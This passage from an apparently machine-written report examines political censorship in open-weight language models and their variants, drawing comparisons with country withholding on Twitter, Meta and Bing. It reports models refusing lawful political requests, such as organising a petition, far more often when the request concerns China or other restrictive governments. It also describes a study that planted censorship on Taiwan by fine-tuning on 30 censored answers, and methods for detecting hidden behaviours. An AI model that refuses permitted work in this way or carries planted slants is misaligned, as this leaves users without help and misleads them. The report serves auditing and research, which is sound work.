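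Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by the tag in which uploaders name the parent model, so they miss any variant whose uploader left it blank. They count only models with more than five downloads, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024. Ajibode and colleagues examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half did not state how they had been derived. They trained a classifier to fill the gaps from each model's settings file and other tags. This raised the number of family lines they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning turned out to be much more common than the tags had suggested. The added labels are predictions, though, and are based partly on settings files, which describe a model's structure rather than its training.

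### What a model card leaves out

A model's card could in principle supply the information that the tags lack. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6 per cent had a card and 75.2 per cent had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2 per cent had a use policy.

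The safety figure is weak evidence that models were tested, because it comes from a search of the cards for safety-related words. Chae and colleagues report that many safety sections offer only general disclaimers and don't describe any testing. The figure for use policies counts only policies that the cards mention, so it excludes the one Alibaba has published for Qwen. Qwen models were 19.2 per cent of the sample, and including them would nearly double the figure. The figure doesn't show whether such policies are legally binding.

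Popular models are also better documented than most. Laufer and colleagues found model cards for only 67 per cent of all models. Nearly all variants that name a parent have a card, but it is on average half as long as the parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards with wording that indicates automatically generated text. So the documentation gets thinner as successive users modify a model, even though there are more changes to document.

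Even a carefully completed card can mislead about ancestry, because the parent field does not cover models that influenced the variant in other ways, such as by writing its training examples or grading its answers. Chae and colleagues call this the problem of hidden heritage. If a company fine-tuned Llama on 50,000 answers written by DeepSeek, the card would correctly list Llama as the parent. But the variant might have picked up DeepSeek's way of discussing Tiananmen, and a deployer reading the card would have no reason to check. The provenance tests in the previous section compare weights, so most of them would also identify Llama as the parent.

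### Edits that nobody has counted

No one appears to have published a count of value edits or of variants edited for a particular country. People who remove refusals usually label their models as such because users search for those labels, which makes it possible to count these models by keyword. But a ministry that edits a chatbot to favor its pension reform has no reason to tag it "biased", and may sincerely consider it more accurate.

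The nearest substitute is the field for languages. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to list fewer languages than their parent models and to drift towards English. This field indicates which users a variant is for, but not the content of its answers. A model in any language may have a strong political slant or none.

Random sampling could put an upper limit on the number of variants with political edits. If auditors compared 300 randomly chosen variants with their parents and found no such edits, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 had one, using the same calculation as for repeated questions. This assumes that the comparison would catch every political edit, which is doubtful because two methods failed to detect that a Gemma model had been trained to treat its user as a woman.

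The sample would also cover only what people choose to publish. 10a Labs lists private repositories, self-hosted models and the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee among the sources its census did not cover. A government or company that adapts a model for its own chatbot does not have to publish the weights, so the variants with the most users may be missing from every count.

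## The record of country-specific filtering on internet platforms

Researchers have counted the posts that social networks hide in one country and show in others, but nobody has counted country-specific models. Companies have filtered posts by country for more than a decade, mostly on government orders. Their record gives some idea of what happens when local versions of a service differ, and of how much outsiders can find out.

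### How filtering moved inside the platforms

A government can order internet providers to block a website, but this usually means blocking all of it. Turkey blocked the whole of Wikipedia from 2017 to January 2020 over articles it considered critical of the government, as Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer recount in *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (2021). Encryption has made finer blocking harder, because a provider can usually see which site someone visits but not which page. Governments therefore began asking the companies that run the sites to hide individual posts.

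Twitter, now called X, introduced country withholding in January 2012. If a government sends a valid legal demand about a post that doesn't break Twitter's own rules, the company hides the post in that country and shows a notice in its place. Twitter first did this in Turkey in 2014, during a two-week ban on the whole site, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) report *How Turkey silences journalists online, one removal request at a time* (2018). Colin Crowell, then Twitter's head of public policy, told CPJ that the alternative was to remove the content globally. Twitter could also have refused, though in Turkey that could have brought another ban.

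Meta follows a similar rule on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to its *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law*, Meta also tells users in most cases which authority asked for the restriction. It makes exceptions for seven places, including India, Brazil and Hong Kong, mainly for legal reasons.

Some companies split their users into groups instead of withholding individual posts by country. ByteDance runs Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere, and people on one cannot interact with people on the other. Tencent offers WeChat to everyone but censors only accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number. *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes both arrangements. WeChat's filter still applies to a Chinese user who moves to Canada and keeps the same account, whereas a Turkish user who flies to Berlin can read tweets withheld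 in Turkey.

In 2015, Twitter users in Turkey could see tweets withheld there just by changing the country in their account settings. Wallach (2016), a computer scientist at Rice University, points this out in *Internet Application Censorship*, a set of conference slides, and warns that governments might respond to such workarounds by demanding worldwide removal.

### National or worldwide removal

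In 2014, in a case about a Spanish citizen, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people could ask a search engine to drop certain results from searches for their name. By 18 July that year, Google had received 91,000 requests covering more than 300,000 web addresses, according to the article *Google Spain v. González* (2025). Google removed results from its European sites, but CNIL, the French data protection authority, wanted them removed from every version of the search engine and fined Google €100,000 for refusing. The court considered how far a removal should reach in Google v CNIL, which it decided in September 2019.

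Supporters of worldwide removal argue that anyone who switches to a foreign version of the search engine can still find the link, so local removal only partly protects the person's privacy. Opponents argue that if France can decide what people in Canada find, so can any other government, and the strictest law would end up applying to everyone.

The court held that EU law does not require worldwide removal. Google must remove the results throughout the EU and, where necessary, use measures that prevent or seriously discourage people there from reaching them through other versions of its search engine. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. Nine days later, in a defamation case against Facebook, it held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering a post taken down worldwide.

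Delisting also limits how open a company can be about what it hides. *Google Spain v. González* notes that a detailed public report on removals, with reasons, could violate the privacy of the people who asked for them. Sun and colleagues raised a similar concern about published model edits.

### Counting withheld tweets in Turkey

Every six months, Twitter published the number of tweets it had withheld. For Turkey, it disclosed 183 for the first half of 2014, as Motherboard reported at the time, and 1,820 for the second half, as the Turkish news site Bianet reported. Rima Tanash, Wallach and their colleagues tested these figures in *Known Unknowns* (2015).

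The researchers first needed to see Twitter as people in Turkey saw it. Wallach's slides describe two failed attempts, one through a free Turkish relay and one through an international research network. The team then noticed that in the data Twitter supplied to programmers, tweets already known to be withheld had an extra field, "withheld_in_countries", followed by a country code such as TR. They opened tweets with this field through a connection that exited in Turkey, and none were visible there. After that, they could do the counting from the United States.

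The team started with 689 users named in published removal demands and expanded the sample through their contacts to 7,642. It also collected tweets from three large Turkish cities. Because tweets are withheld after a delay, the researchers saved them first and checked later which had been marked as withheld.

The tweets from the cities included 3,258 withheld ones, and searching through followers of censored accounts raised the total to 171,652. Both figures come from Lantern's AI-written summary of the paper. Lantern makes software for getting around censorship. Wallach's slides, which cover a longer period, give a total of 205,451 withheld tweets, excluding those from accounts that Twitter had withheld entirely.

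*New research shows Twitter drastically under-reports its censorship* (O'Neill, 2015) quotes Twitter's reply that the conclusions were "false" and the methods "based on skewed data and wild speculation". The data were skewed, since the team looked among people whom Turkey was likely to censor. But this matters much less for the team's total than it would have for an estimate of the share of Turkish tweets that Twitter withheld, because a skewed search can only undercount the total.

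Double counting is a better objection. If Twitter withheld one tweet and the mark also appeared on 50 retweets of it, the company might have counted one and the researchers 51. The researchers therefore removed retweets and pasted copies, which reduced their total to 88,276. Twitter had disclosed 3,981 by June 2015, so the researchers' total fell from about 52 times Twitter's figure to about 22 times.

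Accounts that Twitter had withheld entirely could explain part of the remaining gap. The team identified 46 of these, with about 61,000 marked tweets in total, while Twitter had reported 204. Each one that the team mistook for an ordinary account would have added, on average, over a thousand tweets to the total, but Twitter would have listed it as a single account.

Tanash, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Decline of Social Media Censorship and the Rise of Self-Censorship*, repeated the comparison after the failed Turkish coup of July 2016. They collected 8.5 million tweets from Ankara, Istanbul and Izmir over 75 days, then retrieved each one again by its ID and checked for the Turkish mark. They found it on 142,492 tweets from accounts that Twitter had not withheld entirely. Retweets made up 96 per cent of these, and removing duplicates left 6,402 different tweets, compared with the 489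 that Twitter had disclosed.

| Twitter's disclosure covers | Disclosed | Found with the mark | Found after removing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,003 | 171,652 | not given |
| Up to June 2015 | 3,981 | 205,451 | 88,276 |
| July to December 2016 | 489 | 142,492 | 6,402 |

*Individually withheld tweets in Turkey. The researchers' collection periods differ from Twitter's.*

The comparison for 2016 is the most convincing. The team found 13 times as many tweets as Twitter had disclosed, even though its data covered a shorter period, 15 July to 1 November. Tanash and colleagues advise other researchers not to rely on Twitter's figures. Twitter itself had warned that its reports might be incomplete and that the law sometimes prevented it from publishing a demand.

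Elmas and colleagues later looked for the mark in an archived 1 per cent sample of all tweets up to mid-2020 and found it on 583,437. Twitter reported withholding 28,370 tweets and 3,215 accounts worldwide over roughly the same years. Many of the marked tweets were retweets or came from accounts withheld as a whole. But 168,234 of the marked tweets still withheld in December 2020 came from accounts that were otherwise visible, about six times the number of individual tweets Twitter reported.

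### Limits of the mark

The check through a Turkish connection showed that marked tweets were hidden, but it could not rule out that some unmarked tweets were hidden too. Twitter also removed 97,987 accounts outright after legal requests, about 30 for every account it withheld, and a search for marks would not find the removed accounts. Civil liberties experts told Motherboard that governments and companies often want the same posts gone, and that a company that removes a post under its own rules does not have to report it as censorship.

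People can also remove their own posts before anyone orders them to. After the coup, Tanash and colleagues found 72 per cent fewer marked tweets than in their 2015 data, but 41 per cent of the users in the later sample had deleted tweets, closed their accounts or made them private. The government had arrested people for posts praising the coup, and the researchers attribute part of the fall to fear.

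Where the mark exists, researchers can measure the effects of withholding as well as totals. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (Çetinkaya and Elmas, 2025) used it to compare 197 accounts that Twitter had withheld in at least one country, most of them probably in Turkey, with 197 accounts that had similar numbers of followers and no withheld tweets. In the 30 days after withholding, the withheld accounts' average number of new followers a day fell from 140 to 15, while the control group's fell from 65 to 56. Retweets and likes fell by about a quarter for the withheld accounts and did not fall for the control group.

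The study also covered 38 Russian state-linked accounts that Twitter blocked across the EU and the United Kingdom in 2022. The accounts showed no statistically significant change overall, and some kept growing because their readers lived elsewhere. Country withholding seems to work mainly when an account's audience is in the country that demands it. The control group is rough, since the researchers matched accounts only by followers, not by subject or language.

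All these counts depended on data that Twitter chose to share for free. X ended free access in 2023, so repeating the Turkish studies today would be much harder.

### Filters that reached people in other countries

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggests ways to complete a query as the user types, but it gave outsiders no visible sign when a suggestion had been censored. Chinese law requires companies to censor these suggestions in China. Citizen Lab wanted to know whether Bing also censored them in North America.

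The researchers took 7,186 names in Chinese characters from Chinese Wikipedia and 97,698 names in English letters from English Wikipedia. All belonged to people whose articles had at least 1,000 views in September 2021. For each name they typed three queries into Bing: the name without its last letter, the full name, and the full name followed by a space. If none of the three produced a suggestion containing that name, they called the name suggestionless.

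A name can lack suggestions because nobody searches for it. Citizen Lab therefore counted a name as censored only if Microsoft's data showed at least 35 impressions in the previous six months, a measure of how often people in that region had searched for it. The researchers chose 35 by judgement, because names above that level mostly fell into recognisable groups such as erotic performers or Chinese politicians. This is somewhat circular, since they set the threshold partly by looking at results that resembled censorship. But they also ran a statistical test, which ruled out chance as the reason politically sensitive Chinese names lacked suggestions in the United States.

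The researchers ran the searches in December 2021 from Toronto and from Shaoxing in China, with Bing set to the United States, Canada or China and to different languages. Depending on the combination, 32 to 146 of the Chinese-character names (at most 2 per cent) and 162 to 653 of the English-letter names (at most 0.7 per cent) met the definition. The largest group of these names was related to eroticism. The second largest consisted of Chinese party leaders, dissidents and other people sensitive in Chinese politics, and Bing left out some of them for users in the United States and Canada too. The counts cannot be used to rank countries by severity, because more names reach 35 impressions where more people use Bing.

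The filter also affected people who didn't use Bing. DuckDuckGo, an American search engine, takes its suggestions from Bing, so it had the same gaps, as did the search box in Microsoft Windows. Some names were missing for reasons unrelated to politics. For example, former US vice-president Dick Cheney's name was missing, apparently because of a rule against "dick".

Microsoft responded to the study by saying it had corrected a technical error. In June 2021, when Bing returned no images in the United States and elsewhere for "tank man", the protester who faced a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, the company blamed an accidental human error. Both explanations may be true, but they give little assurance that a filter meant for one country will stay there. An engineer who uses the same code or list of forbidden names in two countries can spread the censorship by accident.

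Apple's filter for custom engravings on its products spread in a similar way. Citizen Lab found that the company applied political censorship designed for mainland China to customers in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where no written law required it. Tencent, by contrast, did not censor WeChat messages between accounts registered outside China, but it analysed them and used the results to build up its censorship of Chinese accounts.

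DuckDuckGo's position resembles that of a firm that builds on a Chinese open-weight model and inherits the restrictions in its weights.

### One set of laws, eight sets of rules

Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found that filtering within China varies between services. It covered eight services that people in China can use to search: the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Bing, the social platforms Weibo, Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu Zhidao, and the online shop Jingdong. Together they had more than 60,000 different filtering rules. Some rules block every result for a query that contains certain words, while others allow results only from selected sources.

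The number of rules was a poor measure of how much a service hides. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more search results. A single rule against any query containing a leader's surname would hide more results than a hundred rules against particular insults would. Bing's broader political censorship also counts against the common expectation that an American company would censor less in China than its local competitors.

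The rules differ between companies because Chinese law makes each company responsible for what appears on its service but describes forbidden content only in general terms. Regulations from 1997 list nine categories of forbidden content, and standards for short videos published in 2019 list 21, including content that harms "the nation's image" and content that glamorises negativity. Each company has to turn such phrases into lists of words, and one that hides too little can be fined or lose its licence. People who use different search engines can therefore see different results under the same law.

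If a government told companies to edit their models in line with phrases like these, the edits would probably vary in the same way. This variation would be harder to map, because Citizen Lab could work out which words triggered each rule, but an edited model may have no list of words.

### What governments wanted hidden

Of the tweets marked as withheld that Elmas and colleagues found on Twitter, 98 per cent were hidden in Turkey, Germany, France, India or Russia. The subjects varied by country. In Germany and France, popular hashtags among affected users suggested white supremacy and hostility to Islam. In India, they concerned Kashmir. Withholding in Turkey peaked when the Turkish army captured the Syrian city of Afrin from Kurdish forces, and the largest increase in Russia coincided with prosecutions of members of Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist group that Russia classes as terrorist.

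Governments often used country-specific filtering against people they could not arrest. Most users whose tweets were hidden in a country appeared to live outside it. Many whose tweets were hidden in Turkey wrote in Turkish from Germany or the United States.

Many of the Twitter accounts withheld in Turkey belonged to journalists and critics of the government. CPJ identified at least 59 withheld accounts belonging to journalists and news outlets, with a combined following of more than six million. According to Lantern, Tanash and colleagues reviewed 46 fully withheld accounts for their 2015 paper and classed 36 as critical of the government and only three as pornography or advertising. Twitter sometimes objected in court, but Turkish judges accepted less than 3 per cent of its objections between 2014 and 2017.

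The same kind of filtering can also protect people. *Missing Links* describes Chinese clean-up campaigns that target fraud, counterfeit drugs and the illegal sale of bank cards, along with "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. An auditor therefore has to look at what a filter hides.

### Withholding in 2025 and 2026

Meta's totals are the largest. It restricted 84.6 million items on Facebook and Instagram under local law in the second half of 2024, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) lists more than 35 million for the first half of 2025 and more than 27 million for the second half.

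These totals contain almost no information about political speech, because Indonesia dominates them. Meta's *Indonesia* reports more than 27 million restricted items there, nearly all of them gambling content that the law requires the company to block automatically. Only about 24,000 items were restricted after reports from the communications ministry. If another government had doubled its demands against journalists, the worldwide total would hardly have changed.

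Individual cases are more informative. Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies* reports that in August 2026 Vietnam demanded restrictions on 100 Facebook pages and profiles, many of them linked to overseas activists and critics of the government. Meta temporarily restricted 23 in Vietnam and did not restrict the other 77. In the same month, Saudi Arabia asked Meta to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles. Meta hid 91 of them in Saudi Arabia and removed the other 92 for breaking its own rules. Only the 91 hidden items, about half of the total, therefore belong in a count of content restricted under local law.

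Vietnam also demanded that Meta adjust the Threads algorithm so that fewer people would see posts about a traffic incident. Meta removed certain topics from the list of trending subjects in Vietnam but left the posts available in feeds and searches, so a researcher looking for withheld posts would have found none. This is the closest case in the platform record to a value edit, which changes emphasis but leaves the facts in place.

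X now discloses less about how much it withholds, and it complies with removal requests more often. X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* lists 97,006 removal requests, 71 per cent of them from Japan, and reports that the company acted on 82 per cent. It acted on 86 per cent of requests from Turkey. Between 2014 and 2017, according to CPJ, it complied at least partly with 24 per cent of Turkish requests. The two figures may not define compliance in the same way, but the difference is large. The report does not give the number of posts or accounts that X withheld. X's narrower *TERREG Report 2025* does, but only for EU orders against terrorist content, under which the company withheld three accounts and 12 posts in 2025.

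In Turkey, withholding has increased sharply. Çetinkaya and Elmas note that in 2025 X withheld the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and the main opposition party's presidential candidate, who had 10 million followers. In August 2026 X also hid the account of his candidacy office. Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu's candidacy account* (2026) reports that X published the court order, said Turkish law required it to comply, and challenged the order in court.

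Turkish authorities issued nearly 5,000 orders to block accounts on X between September and November 2026. This exceeds the total for the previous decade, by Bianet's calculation in *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026). The orders covered journalists, LGBTI+ groups, and people posting about a crisis at an investment fund or the disappearance of children during a trip. Some of those posts may have contained useful warnings for savers or parents. The government cites public safety, while 21 human rights organisations have urged the platforms to resist, according to Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026).

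The orders also reach outside monitors. Bianet's *Turkey bans online censorship monitor's X account* (2026) reported in October that Turkish authorities had blocked the X account of a group that tracks online censorship.

Companies' own reports remain hard to check. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites work by Urman and Makhortykh, who found that platforms mostly published aggregate figures with little explanation of method, and differed in how much they disclosed about government requests. The EU has since introduced a standard format for the reports. But *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot validate the reports because the companies do not give them access to the underlying data.

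### How far the comparison with edited models holds

Twitter's withholding was unusually easy to study because a single company applied it, published totals and many of the orders, showed readers a notice, and marked each hidden tweet. Even so, a university team needed months to discover that the published totals were far too low. Someone who edits an open-weight model could choose to disclose the changes in similar ways but doesn't have to. OpenAI has promised to mark omissions in versions of its chatbot adapted for particular countries, but that promise binds only OpenAI.

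Bing is the better comparison for most edited models, since it hid names from its search suggestions without telling anyone. Citizen Lab still detected the filtering by using Wikipedia as an independent list of names that ought to appear. This took about 315,000 queries for each combination of settings. Testing on that scale is practical because a search engine usually gives the same suggestions each time and a missing name is easy to recognise. The method would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because its answers vary and a slanted answer is harder to recognise than a missing name.

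A tweet withheld in one country remains visible in others, where researchers can read exactly what the government wanted hidden. The nearest equivalent for an edited model is the model it was made from, which may be unknown or lack the same information.

With open weights, an auditor who has both a variant and its parent can compare them directly, which internet platforms never allowed. Citizen Lab could show that Bing's filter affected people in North America but could only suggest reasons, because the code and the lists were on Microsoft's servers. If a deployer keeps a variant's weights private, as when a ministry offers a chatbot only through a website, auditors have no more access than Citizen Lab had to Bing.

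A platform with a single operator is easier to censor as well as to audit. A Turkish court can hide an account from everyone in the country by sending an order to X. It has no similar way to change a model that people have already downloaded, so a reader in Ankara can keep running the original. Defenders of open weights can fairly claim this as protection against censorship. But a court order to a large platform may at least become public and be appealed, as the one concerning İmamoğlu was, while a deployer who edits a model after a call from an official may leave no record.

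Country withholding also hides content only in the chosen country, though users there can sometimes get around it, and the company can lift it by removing the withholding mark. Elmas and colleagues found 319 accounts that Twitter had probably withheld at some point and later made visible again. A weight edit stays in every copy of the file, so a model edited to satisfy the Turkish government has the same gaps when someone uses it in Canada, and the compromise in Google v CNIL has no direct equivalent.

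## Tests of chatbots shaped by national speech rules

To find out whether a government's speech rules have affected a chatbot, researchers have to ask it questions, compare its answers with those of other chatbots, and work out what else could explain any differences. Outsiders could count the posts Twitter withheld in Turkey because Twitter marked them, but a chatbot's answers carry no such mark.

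### Nine models and 145 questions

China requires AI companies to restrict political content and to register their services before launch. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), looked for effects of these rules by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events the government had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. They normally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations.

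| Model | Developed in | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an uncensored Llama 2 | United States | 0 to 2.8% | 6 to 10% (GPT models only) |

*Results for questions asked in Chinese.*

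The Chinese and American models differed clearly in how often they refused to answer, but not in how often they made errors. BaiChuan and ChatGLM made no more errors than the American models, though BaiChuan's figure is probably low partly because the questions it refused couldn't count as errors. Some of the errors were worse for the user than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

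Pan and Xu considered several explanations other than regulation. Chinese models may learn from more Chinese text, from which censors have removed a great deal over the years. If this were the main reason, the models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Chinese developers may also have fewer resources or different customers, but that should affect their models' answers on harmless subjects too. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 questions that Pan and Xu judged less sensitive.

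ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four Chinese models, came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. This timing also fits the idea that regulation increases refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and it came from an academic group that may have had other priorities.

Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational. They compared finished models from different companies, and these models differ in many ways besides the laws that apply to them, so the results cannot establish that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation still looks like an important part of the explanation, because the refusals cluster on subjects the government censors and persist when the questions are in English.

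### Changing only the country

Seven of those nine models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their design also rules out more explanations. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, in versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

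| Models | Request about China | About a foreign country | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models (Llama and Qwen) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

*Share of English requests refused.*

Kimi gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, since the activity was the same. The Chinese models also refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24 per cent of requests to express support for it. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism. The models were less selective than those censors, however, and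 refused 42 per cent of requests to criticise a government even when no collective action was involved.

This experiment shows that the word "China" changes the answer, but not why. The cause could be the training data, deliberate training to refuse, or safety training that had broader effects than the developer intended. The word also changed the American models' answers, though much less.

Liu and colleagues also ran a more conventional comparison of the two groups' averages, which shows how fragile such averages are. The Chinese models' refusal rate for political requests, minus their rate for other harmful requests, was 18 percentage points higher than the same figure for the American models. With only eight models, randomly assigning them to the two groups would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time, and the gap vanished when the researchers left out two of the American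 models. Pan and Xu's groups were almost as small, but the difference in refusals between them was much clearer.

Counting refusals can also miss many evasive answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models sidestepped 23 per cent of the political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English.

CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) gives more examples of this kind of evasion. The Bratislava research institute asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much of the answer in 24 per cent of English responses and 59 per cent of Mandarin ones. Qwen 3.5 did this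 at about the same rate in both languages, but GLM-5 did it in 8 per cent of English responses and 62 per cent of Mandarin ones. CEIAS asked each question only once per language and had Claude score the answers. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosts, and the hosts' own instructions may have caused some of the effect.

Not all models show this pattern. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how readily 19 models complied with requests involving China-critical claims and harmless political ones. For ten of the models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on the China-critical requests.

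### Filters that stay with the service

Variants inherit the refusals in their parent's weights, as the example of DeepSeek-R1 showed, but not the filters on the company's server.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the filters around five services. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 sensitive questions, five times each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They recorded the data sent to the browser as well as the text on the screen, so they could see answers that were hidden from the user.

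When asked who leads China, Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping. The answer reached the user's computer, but a filter on the website replaced it with an error message. The model had not refused, and a copy running without the filter would have given the answer.

The services blocked questions as soon as the user asked them, after a web search, or while the model was writing. Immediate blocking was very consistent, but blocking during the answer varied because the filter reacted to the model's wording, which changed each time. Of 349 questions blocked during the answer, only 29 were blocked at that stage in all five attempts.

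Out of 240 versions of the questions, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Citizen Lab found similar variation among search engines that operate under the same Chinese laws. Ablove and colleagues did not count refusals by the model itself, so a low count doesn't mean that a service is open. In Liu and colleagues' later test, Doubao was the only Chinese model that refused even to classify some of the requests, all of them about organising people in China.

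According to Lantern's summary of their paper, Ablove and colleagues found that these filters also applied to users abroad, with the same blocking in tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The filters therefore reached further than Twitter's country withholding did.

Researchers who test a model through an intermediary can easily mistake a vendor's filter for the model's own behavior, because the intermediary can hide the filter. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight Chinese models refused only 18 of 23,736 attempts at financial questions. But all three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. The researchers recommend attributing a refusal to the model and its access route together.

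The hosted version of a model is sometimes less restricted than the downloadable one. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, compared two versions of Kimi-K2-Thinking. The downloadable version, run without internet access, kept close to the Chinese government's positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. The version on Kimi's international website could search the web, and it gave balanced answers to some of the same questions, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. It began to answer others, but a refusal then replaced the text. Web search probably offset some of the slant in the weights, while a filter added restrictions. The downloaded model comes without the filter, and it can't search the web unless the deployer connects a search tool.

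### Whether variants keep their parent's refusals

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied the censorship built into DeepSeek-R1's weights. It collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored but three comparison models did not treat as harmful. In 97 per cent of cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of openly refusing.

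DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from the same company, censored only 13 per cent of those questions. This suggests that much of the restriction came from R1's later training. However, the researchers chose the questions because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the difference between the models.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. These models censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of the questions, which shows that a model can learn a censored model's skills without learning its censorship. Because they started from Qwen and Llama weights, they don't show what happens when someone modifies R1 itself.

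A model can, however, pick up censorship if its training examples include censored answers. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 95.5 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, but scored about the same in mathematics and science as it did without the added answers. With only ten such answers, the rate was 82 per cent. The censorship also spread to other subjects sensitive in China. A company that bought a dataset to improve its model's mathematics could therefore also introduce political restrictions if the dataset contained a few censored answers.

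Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash to see whether it would inherit DeepSeek's censorship. It did not, but CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* explains that the training data contained nothing sensitive about China and that the two models were unrelated. CTGT plans to repeat the test, training a Qwen model instead.

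Variants that start from a Chinese model's weights are a more direct test. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models, and found official Chinese messaging in all ten. One was a Japanese model built on Qwen2.5 by the company Abeja. Asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations alongside the government's denials. One of its answers described the model as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3, gave a balanced answer in English when asked about Taiwan's history "as its own country". When the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", the chatbot replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

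That report, which the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded, is qualitative. The researchers asked each question three times and did not systematically compare each variant with its parent, or with a similar model built on an American one. A model that quotes a government's denial can also simply be presenting both sides. But a Japanese model's claim to come from Alibaba is hard to explain unless the model inherited it from its parent, and NurAI's response to a misplaced apostrophe suggests that the people who modified it had masked the parent's training without replacing it.

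In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless text. The match held on other subjects but failed on politically sensitive questions about China. The chat version evidently processes those questions differently, though the researchers do not infer why Alibaba's training had this effect.

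A modifier can remove the refusals, as Perplexity did with its retrained R1, which censored none of its answers to Naseh and colleagues' questions. Removing the slant is harder. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that models with their refusals removed still showed a bias about Taiwan, which varied with the script the question was written in. People in Taiwan may choose such a model because it no longer refuses political questions, and then have less reason to suspect its answers.

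### Criticism of governments around the world

Restrictions can also appear in models that nobody adapted for a particular country. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies, only one of them Chinese. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust. In March 2026 it asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five places were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

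On average, the models refused 34 per cent of the requests about the restrictive governments and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones.

| Model | Permissive governments | Restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
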